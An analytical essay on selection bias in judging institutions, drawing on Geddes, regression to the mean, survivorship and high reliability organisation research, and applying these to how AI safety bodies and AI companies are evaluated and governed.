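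The method of difference needs two cases that are alike in every other relevant way, and it assumes that identical conditions always produce identical results. Suppose two regulators are alike in every relevant way, and each oversees an industry that averages one serious accident every ten years. The chance that exactly one of them goes a decade without a serious accident is 47%, and people could then credit any trivial difference between them. Mill thought that neither method could settle political questions, because political outcomes have many causes and no two countries differ in only one respect.

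### Choosing cases by their outcome

The best-known warning in political science about studying only successes comes from Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. She re-examined several influential arguments whose proponents had selected on the outcome, meaning they chose cases for their success (or failure) and then looked for what those cases shared. One argument was that repressing trade unions helps poor countries grow. Scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments tightly controlled workers. They offered several plausible explanations, including that docile workers attract foreign investment.

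Geddes tested this on a much wider set of developing countries by comparing repression of labour with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. She left out Communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. She scored repression in each country from 1 (unions were free and strikes fairly common) to 4 (unions were illegal or wholly controlled, strikes never happened, or violence against workers was severe).

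The relationship between labour repression and growth disappeared. Differences in repression accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth, and the slope was slightly negative. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, they accounted for 1%. Slow-growing countries repressed labour about as often as fast-growing ones, which a study of only five fast-growing countries could not have shown.

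When Geddes looked only at East Asia, however, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth and seemed to help. Although nobody picked the countries for their growth, choosing this region came close to doing so, because East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. A study of AI safety institutes limited to rich democracies would carry the same risk if wealth and stable government already make accidents less likely there.

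Geddes argued that the original evidence gave no reason to believe the theory, but she did not claim to have disproved it. She scored repression herself from American government reports on human rights, and a simple comparison of two variables could hide an effect that appears once other causes are taken into account.

Adding a few contrasting cases may not be enough if they test the wrong part of an argument. The sociologist Theda Skocpol explained the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions as the result of foreign military pressure on states with a particular social structure. She compared these with countries that had no revolution, but only to test the claim about social structure. Geddes tested the claim about foreign pressure on nine Latin American countries that she judged to have this structure. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory,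 and she allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. She found seven such defeats without a revolution, two revolutions without a defeat (Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979), and only one revolution that followed a defeat, in Bolivia. Geddes acknowledged that her measure of threat was crude and that she had not chosen the countries at random.

A study's end date can also select on the outcome. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that countries eventually learn to control inflation, partly on the basis of Chile, where inflation was 33% in 1959, 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. His data ended that year. Geddes extended the series to 1972, found no sign that Chile had learned to control inflation, and attributed the two good years to the policies of an unusual conservative government. An evaluation of a safety institution can go wrong in the same way if someone commissions it because the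 institution has just had two good years.

### Why adding failures may not be enough

Geddes's remedy was to study a representative set of cases, including failures. This shows which features are equally common among successes and failures, but a useless design can still look effective.

Imagine 10,000 agencies, some of which have adopted a fashionable design that has no effect on success. A fifth of the agencies are in a favourable environment, where the chance of success is 30%. The rest are in an unfavourable one, where it is 2%. Agencies in the favourable environment have more money and attention, so 80% of them have adopted the design, compared with 42.5% of the others.

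| Environment | Design | Agencies | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Yes | 1,600 | 480 | 30% |
| Favourable | No | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Unfavourable | Yes | 3,400 | 68 | 2% |
| Unfavourable | No | 4,600 | 92 | 2% |
| Both together | Yes | 5,000 | 548 | 11% |
| Both together | No | 5,000 | 212 | 4% |

Someone who studies only the 760 successes will find that 548 of them, or 72%, have the design. A more careful researcher will also check the 9,240 failures and find that only 4,452, or 48%, have it. The design then seems to work, because agencies with it appear more than twice as likely to succeed (11% with it, 4% without). This conclusion is wrong, and a larger sample would make researchers more confident in it without correcting it.

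The error disappears when we compare agencies within the same environment. With or without the design, 30% succeed in the favourable environment and 2% in the unfavourable one. We can make this comparison only because 400 agencies in the favourable environment lacked the design.

The comparison also depends on sorting the agencies correctly. Suppose the researcher mislabels the environment of a random fifth of each group. Among the agencies labelled "favourable", 20% of those with the design would succeed, compared with 9% of those without it, so the useless design would still seem to double the success rate. This is a serious problem when comparing AI companies, because conditions such as competitive pressure and the skill of attackers are hard to grade even roughly.

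### Why the best records mislead

The highest-ranked institutions are a poor guide to good design even when all institutions work in the same environment. An extreme result is usually partly luck, so the next result tends to be closer to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Luck has more influence on small organisations. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, explains this with a formula from the eighteenth-century mathematician Abraham de Moivre:

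standard error of an average = σ / √n

Here σ measures how much individuals vary, and n is the number of individuals in the average. The average score of a school with 25 pupils will therefore vary by chance four times as much as that of a school with 400.

Wainer and a colleague tested this on the reading scores of ten- and eleven-year-olds at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania. Six of the 50 best schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as we would expect if size made no difference. But nine of the 50 worst were also among the 50 smallest. Across all the schools, scores had no apparent relationship to size.

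Awards schemes can make this noise look like evidence. Andrew Gelman's blog (2005) quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok on North Carolina, which paid schools for improving their test scores. The smallest tenth of schools had won the state's highest honour 27% of the time, compared with about 1% for the largest tenth. The worst schools were also among the smallest.

The Gates Foundation and other donors spent heavily on smaller schools, partly because so many of the best schools were small. In 2005 the foundation said it was moving away from breaking up large high schools. Wainer regards the effort as an expensive misunderstanding of de Moivre's formula, and he found that older pupils in Pennsylvania did better in larger schools. However, a 2012 study by the research organisation MDRC, described in Education Next's *Behind the Headline*, found that students at small public high schools in New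 York City were more likely to graduate. Small schools may still be a good idea, even though the rankings were bad evidence for them.

AI safety institutions that oversee little activity will also tend to crowd both ends of a ranking. One way to correct for this is Kelley's equation, which Wainer describes in words as moving an observed score towards the average of its group:

best estimate = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

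Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences, from 0 (all luck) to 1 (no luck). Suppose the average safety institution scores 50. A small institution scores 90 with a reliability of 0.4, so the best estimate of its true score is 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 66. A large one scores 75 with a reliability of 0.8, so its estimate is 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 70. The large institution is probably better, even though it scored 15 points lower.

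Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, show that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain why. People and organisations differ both in ability and in how strongly early success leads to more success. If the second difference is large enough, most of the very top performers will be those whose early luck led to further success, and the most able will tend to rank just below them.

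Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that had reached only 22 to 30 had the best predicted position for their next single.

This kind of snowballing could affect AI safety institutions too. An institute that finds an alarming flaw early may become famous, and fame can bring money, recruits and access to models. Better staff can make an institute more effective, whereas a hit song does not make its singer more talented. The famous institute might therefore really be the best, but a government that copied its rules would still be disappointed, because the institute's success came from resources that the copy would lack.

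Copying the most successful can also make sense. Liu and Tsay accept that they are often both luckier and better than everyone else, in which case imitators gain on average. Copying is least justified when early success makes later success more likely, or when many competitors take large risks to finish first.

#### Failures that disappear

Risky practices look better than they are when failed organisations disappear from view. Denrell made this argument in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Suppose 100 cautious companies each earn $5 million a year. Of another 100 companies that gamble, half earn $20 million and half lose $10 million. Both groups average $5 million, but if the companies that lose money close, the surviving gamblers earn four times as much as the cautious companies.

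A list of today's AI safety teams leaves out the teams that companies disbanded, and people rarely present a disbanded team's procedures as best practice. Surviving many rounds of selection also does not guarantee quality. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found that even in a simple model, the average skill of survivors can rise at first and eventually fall as selection continues.

#### Ratings influenced by the result

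Collecting the missing failures would not fully solve the problem, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out. Denrell told Krakovsky that a manager who ignores doubters is called visionary if the project works and reckless if it doesn't.

Phil Rosenzweig's book *The Halo Effect* (2007) applies this criticism to research on successful companies. While the share price of the network equipment maker Cisco was rising, journalists praised its attention to customers and its skill at buying other firms, and many of them criticised it on the same points after the price collapsed. Rosenzweig also discusses an experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, who asked small groups to forecast a company's results and then told them, at random, that they had done well or badly. Members of the groups told they had done well remembered better communication and more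 team spirit than the others.

Evaluators could guard against this by asking people to rate a safety team's written powers and procedures without telling them the team's name or record, although raters may still recognise the few institutions that everyone has heard of.

### What successes can establish

A single success can show that something is possible. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, notes that South Africa voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons, which shows that a state can choose to give them up. Similarly, one government institute that recruits first-rate AI researchers would show that civil service pay does not make this impossible, but not how likely other governments are to manage it.

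Successes can also refute claims that something is necessary. If someone says that no regulator can succeed without a particular power, we should look for successful regulators that lack it, so it makes sense to choose cases by their outcome. In the invented example above, 212 of the 760 successful agencies lacked the design, so it cannot be necessary for success.

Confirming that something is necessary takes many more cases. If we pick five successes at random and all five have the design, as many as 45% of all successes could still lack it (if 45% did, the chance of drawing five with the design would be 0.55⁵, or about 5%). Even a necessary feature may not be worth recommending, because unsuccessful agencies may have it too, as they do telephones.

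Studying successes closely is also a good way to come up with hypotheses. Geddes calls such studies ideal for examining in detail how something came about, and she thinks they can uncover facts that existing theories cannot explain. But she objects to using the same cases to test the theory they suggested. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, adds that this bias should concern even researchers who do not care whether their findings apply elsewhere. It also warns that misunderstandings about the outcome under study sometimes hold up debates about selection bias.

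Success is much stronger evidence when it would otherwise be very unlikely. If an agency does well despite little money, hostile politicians and a dangerous industry, easy conditions cannot explain its success. Some researchers have therefore looked for such agencies.

### Good agencies in weak states

These researchers study "pockets of effectiveness", public agencies that work well in states where most do not. In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin Metz McDonnell compared several in Ghana, including parts of the central bank and the finance ministry, with more typical Ghanaian agencies. She also used historical cases from other countries. In her account, the best agencies depended on small groups of committed officials who had enough freedom to recruit like-minded colleagues and protect their way of working from the political favouritism around them.

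Comparing agencies within one state is much better than comparing admired agencies from around the world. Agencies in the same state share a constitution, an economy and a government, so none of these can by itself explain why one does better than another. The researcher can also compare outstanding agencies with ordinary ones and rule out any feature they all share as the explanation for the difference.

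Agencies in the same state can still have very different environments. A central bank has a fairly narrow task, measurable results, and foreign lenders who care about its competence, while a rural school inspectorate may have none of these. Politicians may also give more freedom to agencies they already trust, in which case the freedom is partly a result of good performance. And if researchers choose cases by asking people which agencies have good reputations, the halo effect can bias the selection.

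An outstanding agency may also owe part of its lead to weakening other agencies. If it hires the ten best officials from neighbouring agencies, it improves while they get worse, so the gap between them overstates the benefit of its design. If a government adopted the design everywhere, the agencies could not all gain by hiring each other's best officials.

Successes against the odds also need to be compared with failures. In the invented example, 160 agencies succeeded in the unfavourable environment, and 42.5% of them had the design. Exactly the same share of the agencies that failed in that environment had it. Someone who studied only the 160 successes would miss this and might find the 42.5% impressive.

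A stronger study would compare agencies with similar tasks, or the same agency before and after it gained more freedom, and would include agencies that gained this freedom and still performed badly. The same approach could work inside a large AI company, where several product teams may have different safety reviewers but the same board, budget process and competitors. The comparison would still be misleading if the most careful reviewers worked on the product that attracted the most attackers.

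### Historical analogies in AI governance

AI has a short history, so people who design its institutions often borrow from older technologies. Bommasani and colleagues defend this in their advice to California. They argue that the science of evaluating AI is immature, so they count historical cases as evidence alongside simulations and technical tests. Borrowing is reasonable when the alternative is guessing, but analogies have all the problems of other small samples.

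*Examples of early action on risks* (2016), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for past efforts that resembled AI safety work in six ways: the risk was unfamiliar, leading scientists showed little concern, the prediction was complicated, the solution was useful for little else, there was little feedback along the way, and people acted at least fifteen years before the expected danger. Some people had argued that very few successful efforts fit this description, so AI safety work would probably fail too. AI Impacts pointed out that successes could be rare because such efforts usually fail or because people rarely make them, and only the first would be a reason for pessimism.

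This is the right way to begin, because it selects cases by their resemblance to AI safety before considering whether they succeeded. But the search produced only four examples, all concerning nuclear weapons. Three involved the physicist Leó Szilárd: his secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction, his campaign to stop physicists publishing their findings, and the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt. The fourth was a novel by H. G. Wells. AI Impacts rated how well each example fitted the description, but not whether it had worked. Even if all four had worked, the three Szilárd examples would be too closely connected to count as independent cases.

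Vermeer's report, the first in the think tank RAND's "What Is AI Like?" project, covers nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four because influential people were already proposing to copy how they were governed, and because they differ in important ways. He did not choose them for their success, so the report includes failures, such as American export controls on encryption, which motivated users got around and which probably reduced American software companies' sales.

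Vermeer compares the four technologies on whether they pose security or safety risks, have military as well as civilian uses, have high barriers to entry, and involve physical assets that governments can control. He then recommends different models for different kinds of AI. For example, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor. But four yes-or-no characteristics can combine in 16 ways, and four technologies can cover at most four of them. We cannot tell from these cases which characteristic made a model succeed, or what would happen with a combination that none of them had.

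#### Testing a claim about moratoria

Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without consensus about the risks. His main evidence is two cases from genetic engineering. In the 1970s, scientists agreed to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and by one account every academic and industrial research centre complied. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed that the research could continue under restrictions. In 2015, scientists called for a moratorium on editing the DNA of human embryos in ways that children would inherit. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies from edited embryos, and later went to prison.

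Vermeer attributes the difference largely to consensus. The first group of scientists was small and agreed about a narrow set of technical dangers, while the second debate involved ethical questions on which people could not agree. This argument uses Mill's method of difference, which requires the two cases to be alike in other respects. But by Vermeer's own account, the second debate also had many more participants and larger commercial interests. Either could have made a moratorium harder to maintain, even with full agreement about the risks.

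The two moratoria also lasted for very different lengths of time. The first ran for about seven months, from the public call in July 1974 to the Asilomar conference in February 1975. The second had lasted about three and a half years when the Chinese scientist made his announcement. Suppose that each moratorium would be violated once every three and a half years on average. A seven-month moratorium would still have an 85% chance of ending without a violation (e^(−0.583/3.5)), so the first could easily have held because it was short.

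The verdict also depends on what counts as success. Vermeer calls it an unequivocal success that only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons when dozens could have, but he treats the birth of the edited babies as a failure of governance. If one known violation in three and a half years is a failure, the spread of nuclear weapons to several more states after the 1968 non-proliferation treaty looks like a failure too.

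If restraint requires consensus, there should be no cases of restraint without it. Human cloning is a possible exception. Vermeer cites it as a failure of international governance, which he attributes to the difficulty of agreeing on ethics, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Whether the case counts as a failure therefore depends on whether we measure treaties or cloned babies. National bans, technical difficulty and lack of demand may explain why there are no known cloned babies, so the case does not prove that moratoria can work without consensus.

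The 2023 call for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems fits Vermeer's conclusion better. There was no consensus on the risks, and he notes that even many who signed the call ignored it. But AI companies were also competing hard at the time, and might have ignored the call even if they had agreed about the danger.

A better test would start with a list of every moratorium that scientists or governments have proposed for dangerous research, including forgotten ones. Researchers would rate how much consensus each one had, using documents written before the outcome was known, and compare moratoria of similar length and commercial stakes. For now, it is plausible that a moratorium on AI research would need consensus to succeed, but the two genetic engineering cases add little support for this.

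## High reliability organisations and the conditions they worked under

In the mid-1980s, a small group at the University of California, Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. The founders were Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Karlene Roberts, a professor of organisational behaviour, and Gene Rochlin, who had trained as a physicist. They called them "high reliability organisations", a term that has since spread to hospitals and to debates about AI companies. Critics say the original organisations owed their safety records largely to conditions that few others have.

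### What the Berkeley group observed

The Berkeley group studied organisations that could easily have had disasters but hadn't, whereas most research on dangerous technology at the time began with a disaster and worked backwards. Its subjects were American air traffic control, two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, including its nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) explains that the group deliberately picked organisations it believed already performed very reliably. It therefore selected on the outcome, and never meant to draw a large sample and check which organisations qualified.

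Three senior researchers followed the two carriers over three years, going to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the flight deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned how the tower launched and recovered aircraft. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use early on, because researchers need to know the basics of how an organisation works before they can use them well.

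The group and its followers credited four features. Leaders gave priority to both safety and performance, and people throughout the organisation agreed on these goals. Authority was decentralised, but within a strong common culture. An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, yet Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day (*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, 1987). In emergencies and busy periods, the people with the most relevant expertise made the decisions, whatever their rank.

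The organisations also worked hard to learn from small errors and near misses, since learning from large ones was too dangerous. They relied on redundancy, duplicating equipment or tasks so that a backup existed when something failed. Roberts reports that on the carriers, one crew member watched another's work, and people could pass on urgent information through twenty kinds of communication device.

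Later lists differ. Daniel Little's essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that a well-known handbook by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe reduces the theory to five maxims, such as paying attention to weak signals of trouble, and gives no prominence to redundancy or to the priority that top managers place on safety. An organisation could follow one list and neglect much of another, so it is hard to tell whether any organisation has applied the theory and still failed.

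Researchers also cannot tell from observation which practices matter. Roberts admits that she and her colleagues knew little about the history of the organisations they visited, and probably failed to recognise procedures that no longer served a purpose. She retells an apocryphal story about an American artillery crew just before the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched, and nobody knew why until a veteran explained that he was holding the horses. A visitor impressed by the crew's shooting might have recommended that other crews copy the gesture.

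### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a much gloomier view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He argued that two properties make a system prone to accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, define both:

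- Interactive complexity is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand.
- Tight coupling means that the parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one quickly affects the rest.

In a system with both properties, small faults can combine in ways nobody expected, and the effects can spread before anyone understands what is happening. These accidents are "normal" in the sense that they are built into the system, though they can still be rare. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

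He also distrusted redundancy, because every backup adds parts that can interact. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Perrow's theory is hard to test. He charted industries by complexity and coupling, but acknowledged in a footnote that he might have inferred their positions partly from how often they had accidents. If he did, the chart cannot be used to explain the accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) adds that the chart matches the accident record poorly. Perrow rated aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, but commercial flying is very safe and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He put manufacturing at the safe end, although oil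 refineries and chemical plants have many accidents.

### The case that conditions made these organisations safe

Nancy Leveson and her co-authors, most of them engineers, were just as critical of the Berkeley group. They argued mainly that the organisations it studied shared several helpful conditions, any of which could explain much of their safety.

The systems these organisations ran were loosely coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and limits what passes between them. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that they usually have time to correct a mistake. The crew of an aircraft carrier can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good records of these systems support Perrow's theory, because he predicted trouble only where coupling was tight.

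The people running high reliability organisations also understood their technology almost completely. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, wrote in 1991 that staff "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Space Shuttle engineers did not understand their vehicle this well. They had known for two decades that foam broke off the fuel tank at launch, but they still did not fully understand why. The Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, in some cases only if a backup failed too. At any time, NASA had over 3,000 waivers that allowed flights to go ahead with possible problems unresolved.

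These organisations also changed slowly. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75. Staff could therefore learn from long experience of the same equipment, which is rarely possible at a company that competes by inventing new products.

Finally, safety seldom conflicted with another goal. Air traffic control exists to prevent collisions. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In war, the crew would have had to weigh pilots' safety against the needs of a battle. By contrast, before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station, even though its managers said they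 put safety first.

The same conditions affect whether the credited features work. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, which the Berkeley group took as a sign of healthy decentralisation. Leveson and colleagues point out that this is the only decision the sailor can make, and that it is safe because there is usually little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. They lacked the information to know that breaking off the landing was also risky.

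Redundancy has similar limits. It protects well against parts that fail independently and at random, but poorly against a flaw in the design. The shuttle Challenger had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Managers launched on a cold morning in 1986 partly because they trusted the backup, and both seals failed.

#### A definition that excludes hardly anyone

Roberts suggested identifying a high reliability organisation by counting how many times it could have failed catastrophically but did not. If the count was in the tens of thousands, the organisation qualified. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous operation could in principle fail at any second, so nearly every organisation still operating would qualify.

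A plant that could fail once a minute has about 43,800 chances to fail in a month, so it could have a catastrophe every month and still avoid tens of thousands of others. Critics would rather compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period than count avoided failures. They say landing on an aircraft carrier has a higher accident rate than many other risky activities, so one of the best-known examples in high reliability theory may not have been exceptionally safe.

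#### How much the objection proves

All this makes it impossible to credit the four features with the good records. The Berkeley group had no carrier or control centre to compare that lacked the features but worked under the same conditions. But the features could have prevented many accidents. A loosely coupled system gives people time to correct mistakes, and they may use that time better if they are alert and well trained.

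Some of the helpful conditions were choices. Engineers and officials divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so loose coupling is part of the design of air traffic control. Copying this spacing might do more to reproduce the system's success than copying the culture of the control room.

The claim that peacetime helped aircraft carriers operate safely is plausible but poorly supported. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and in war. They cite two incidents as evidence that combat matters. In one, the carrier Enterprise ran aground, and in the other, the USS Vincennes, which was a cruiser and not a carrier, shot down an Iranian airliner.

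### How the high reliability researchers replied

Parts of the Berkeley group's own work contradict the picture of a calm and stable setting. Rochlin and colleagues described carrier flight operations as the most extreme activity they studied, with the least stable environment and the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. The two sides may have meant different things by stability. The equipment on a carrier changes over decades, while the weather, the ship's movement and the position of aircraft on deck change by the minute. A crew can practise for these frequent changes much more easily than for a technology that nobody has used before.

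La Porte answered in 1994 that his group had never intended to refute Perrow, and that its work could be read as continuing Perrow's. According to Bourrier, it was largely Scott Sagan who turned the two bodies of research into rival theories, one optimistic and one pessimistic. Perrow rejected La Porte's attempt to reconcile them and accused the researchers of getting too close to the people they studied. They could have replied that he and Sagan worked mostly from documents, often written after something had gone wrong, which reveal little about ordinary days.

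On the problem of definition, Roberts points to six criteria that Rochlin published in 1993. A high reliability organisation

- must stay highly reliable or safe to be allowed to continue operating;
- must also provide a high level of service;
- cannot easily trade safety for capacity, because errors have such serious consequences;
- avoids learning by trial and error, since the first error could be its last;
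- has to manage complex technology in real time, including events that it can foresee only in outline;
- will face criticism almost immediately if its safety or its service declines.

These criteria are much stricter than counting the failures that did not happen. They also allow a better test, because none of them requires a good safety record. A researcher could list every organisation that meets them, including any that had disasters, and check whether those with the four features did better. Researchers have mostly not done this, and Roberts concedes that most work in the field still starts by choosing organisations thought or expected to be highly reliable.

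Most of the criteria also describe the organisation's environment, meaning what outsiders demand and what the technology allows, rather than its internal workings. Bourrier argues that the first half of the theory was always that organisations became highly reliable because society would not tolerate their failure. Imitators forgot that half and treated the internal features as a recipe. The theory's founders had avoided giving recommendations, and Rochlin thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a better name.

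The name causes another difficulty after an accident. In 2001 the American submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship and sank it, killing nine people. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2003) describes the submarine as going from a high reliability organisation to a low reliability one within hours. If an organisation loses the title as soon as it has an accident, high reliability organisations will have few accidents by definition, though the newsletter's description may be a fair account of how quickly discipline can slip.

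Bourrier's own research took a better approach to these questions by comparing several nuclear power plants, including Diablo Canyon. She found that workers often departed from written procedures at some plants and rarely at others, and she traced the difference to how each plant organised its work. The plants used broadly the same technology, so the technology alone is unlikely to explain the difference. However, she measured how often people adjusted the rules, not how often they had accidents.

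### Sagan's test on American nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tried to test the two theories against each other on the American nuclear arsenal. The case seemed likely to favour the high reliability school because political and military leaders badly wanted to avoid an accidental detonation or launch, money was plentiful, the warning systems had backups, and military discipline provided a strong culture. If those features worked, there should have been few serious close calls, backups should have contained them, and the armed forces should have learned from each one.

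Perrow's theory instead led Sagan to expect that radars, bombers and missiles on high alert would interact in ways nobody had planned for. It also led him to expect that safety devices would sometimes create danger, and that officers would have reasons to play down mistakes that could damage their careers or their service.

Sagan searched military records and found many more close calls than the official picture suggested. Several happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region, and faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin set off the klaxon that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. Someone drove onto the runway and stopped them before they took off.

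As a redundant check on its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, the United States kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling nearby, so that the crew could see whether the station still existed if it stopped transmitting. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. Its weapons did not produce a nuclear explosion, but if they had, the blast could have destroyed both the radar and the bomber meant to check on it, and commanders might have taken this for a Soviet attack. In 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system and appeared on screens as a massive Soviet missile attack.

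Sagan concluded that this evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. The absence of an accidental detonation could not decide between the two theories, because the high reliability school would expect none and Perrow's theory predicts that one will happen eventually, but not when. By the rule of three, the 48 years from 1945 to 1993 without an accidental detonation are compatible with a rate as high as one every 16 years.

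The close calls could reflect luck or strong defences, as Leveson and colleagues note, and the close calls alone cannot show which. Thirty independent close calls that all ended safely would be compatible with a 10% chance of disaster in each. The way people kept them from becoming disasters can also be read both ways. Perrow's supporters can call the car on the runway at Volk Field a lucky improvisation, while their opponents can call it the kind of quick action by people on the spot that high reliability organisations encourage.

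The causes of the incidents are more informative. High reliability theory has no ready explanation for a backup that could have started the war it was meant to prevent, or for a bear that set off an alarm at one base and, through faulty wiring, nearly launched nuclear-armed fighters from a base in another state. But Sagan was looking for close calls, so finding them doesn't show that nuclear command was unusually accident-prone. To judge that, we would need to know how many alarms and alerts went as planned, and to search another organisation's archives just as thoroughly.

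### Moving the features into hospitals

Hospitals have made the largest effort to copy high reliability organisations. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, a report on deaths from preventable medical errors, and hospital managers began to look to aviation and nuclear power for help. Their efforts could provide much better evidence than the original studies, because researchers can measure harm before and after the change and compare hospitals that made it with those that did not.

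The best-known results in the AI debate are much weaker. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes one of them in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022). After a hospital group introduced organisational changes, its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The group defined these events as departures from the standard of care that reached a patient and caused more than minor or minimal temporary harm. Staff reported unusual events to a risk department, where a specialist decided whether to ask the chief medical officer for an investigation.

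This before-and-after study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the programme's effect from that of anything else that changed in American hospitals over the nine years. If the group started the programme after a bad period, regression to the mean could also explain part of the fall. The outcome also depended on reporting and judgement by the hospital's own staff. Nurses were trained to report events, but doctors had no formal training in reporting and mostly passed their concerns to nurses. A specialist who judged borderline cases more leniently each year could have produced the same fall. Raemon himself found a drop to zero hard to believe, and noted that the standard of care is a vague measure.

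A 2005 case study by Roberts and several colleagues is more informative. A children's intensive care unit adopted high reliability practices, then returned to a more traditional medical hierarchy when its leadership changed. The unit's results then got worse, which a general improvement in medicine would not explain. But the change of leaders could itself have caused the decline, and so could chance, since a single ward can easily have a few bad years.

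The features may also work differently in a hospital. Air traffic controllers can hold aircraft on the ground when conditions are dangerous, but a doctor who delays an operation may put the patient at risk. Leveson and colleagues argue that putting safety before other goals therefore makes little sense in medicine, where most decisions trade one risk for another. Bourrier doubts that health care will ever be a high reliability organisation. Roberts is more hopeful, but in *Caveats for high reliability in healthcare* (2018) she and her colleagues expect that even highly reliable groups of hospitals and clinics would work very differently from the original cases.

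### Whether the lessons transfer to AI companies

Raemon looked into this research because he expected AI companies to build systems that would be dangerous to run. He thought some of the advice carried over easily, such as tracking small failures and auditing current practice. But he saw a problem with feedback in AI research, where researchers keep trying new things and might not discover a dangerous property of a model until long after someone introduced it. Controllers, reactor operators and nurses do roughly the same thing many times, and a mistake usually shows up soon.

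He suspected that designing new aircraft was a better parallel than flying existing ones. He also worried about letting the greatest experts decide, because the people who know most about building AI may not be the ones who think hardest about how it could go wrong.

In a 2023 follow-up, Raemon used the hospital group's figures to suggest that a company might need at least nine years to change its culture. If true, this would be important for AI, where nine years is a long time. But one hospital group cannot set a minimum for other organisations, and Raemon later wrote that he assumed the graph was exaggerated and confused. He spent a couple of months trying to find out why safety-minded staff at the leading laboratories did not emphasise high reliability more, but his efforts petered out.

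Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who once worked at an engineering firm, asked a related question in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026). He focused more on how engineers build a device that must not fail than on how people run it. He was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who wanted AI safety researchers to write detailed specifications of how AI systems should behave and had argued that they were foolish to reject the practices of other engineering professions.

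According to Byrnes, high-reliability engineers know exactly what their device should do and under what conditions. They understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They then compare test measurements with those predictions, so a mismatch can reveal something they missed. Some of his former colleagues built a sensor for a probe that flew into the Sun's outer atmosphere, and it worked the first time even though they could not rehearse the flight.

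Byrnes thinks none of this is possible today for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found a company and run it for years without human help. Nobody could write down in advance what such a system should do each day, because its value would lie in inventing things nobody had thought of. But he also thinks the engineers' methods are the minimum for anything that has to work the first time, including a powerful AI acting freely in the world. He criticises the companies racing to build AGI on these grounds.

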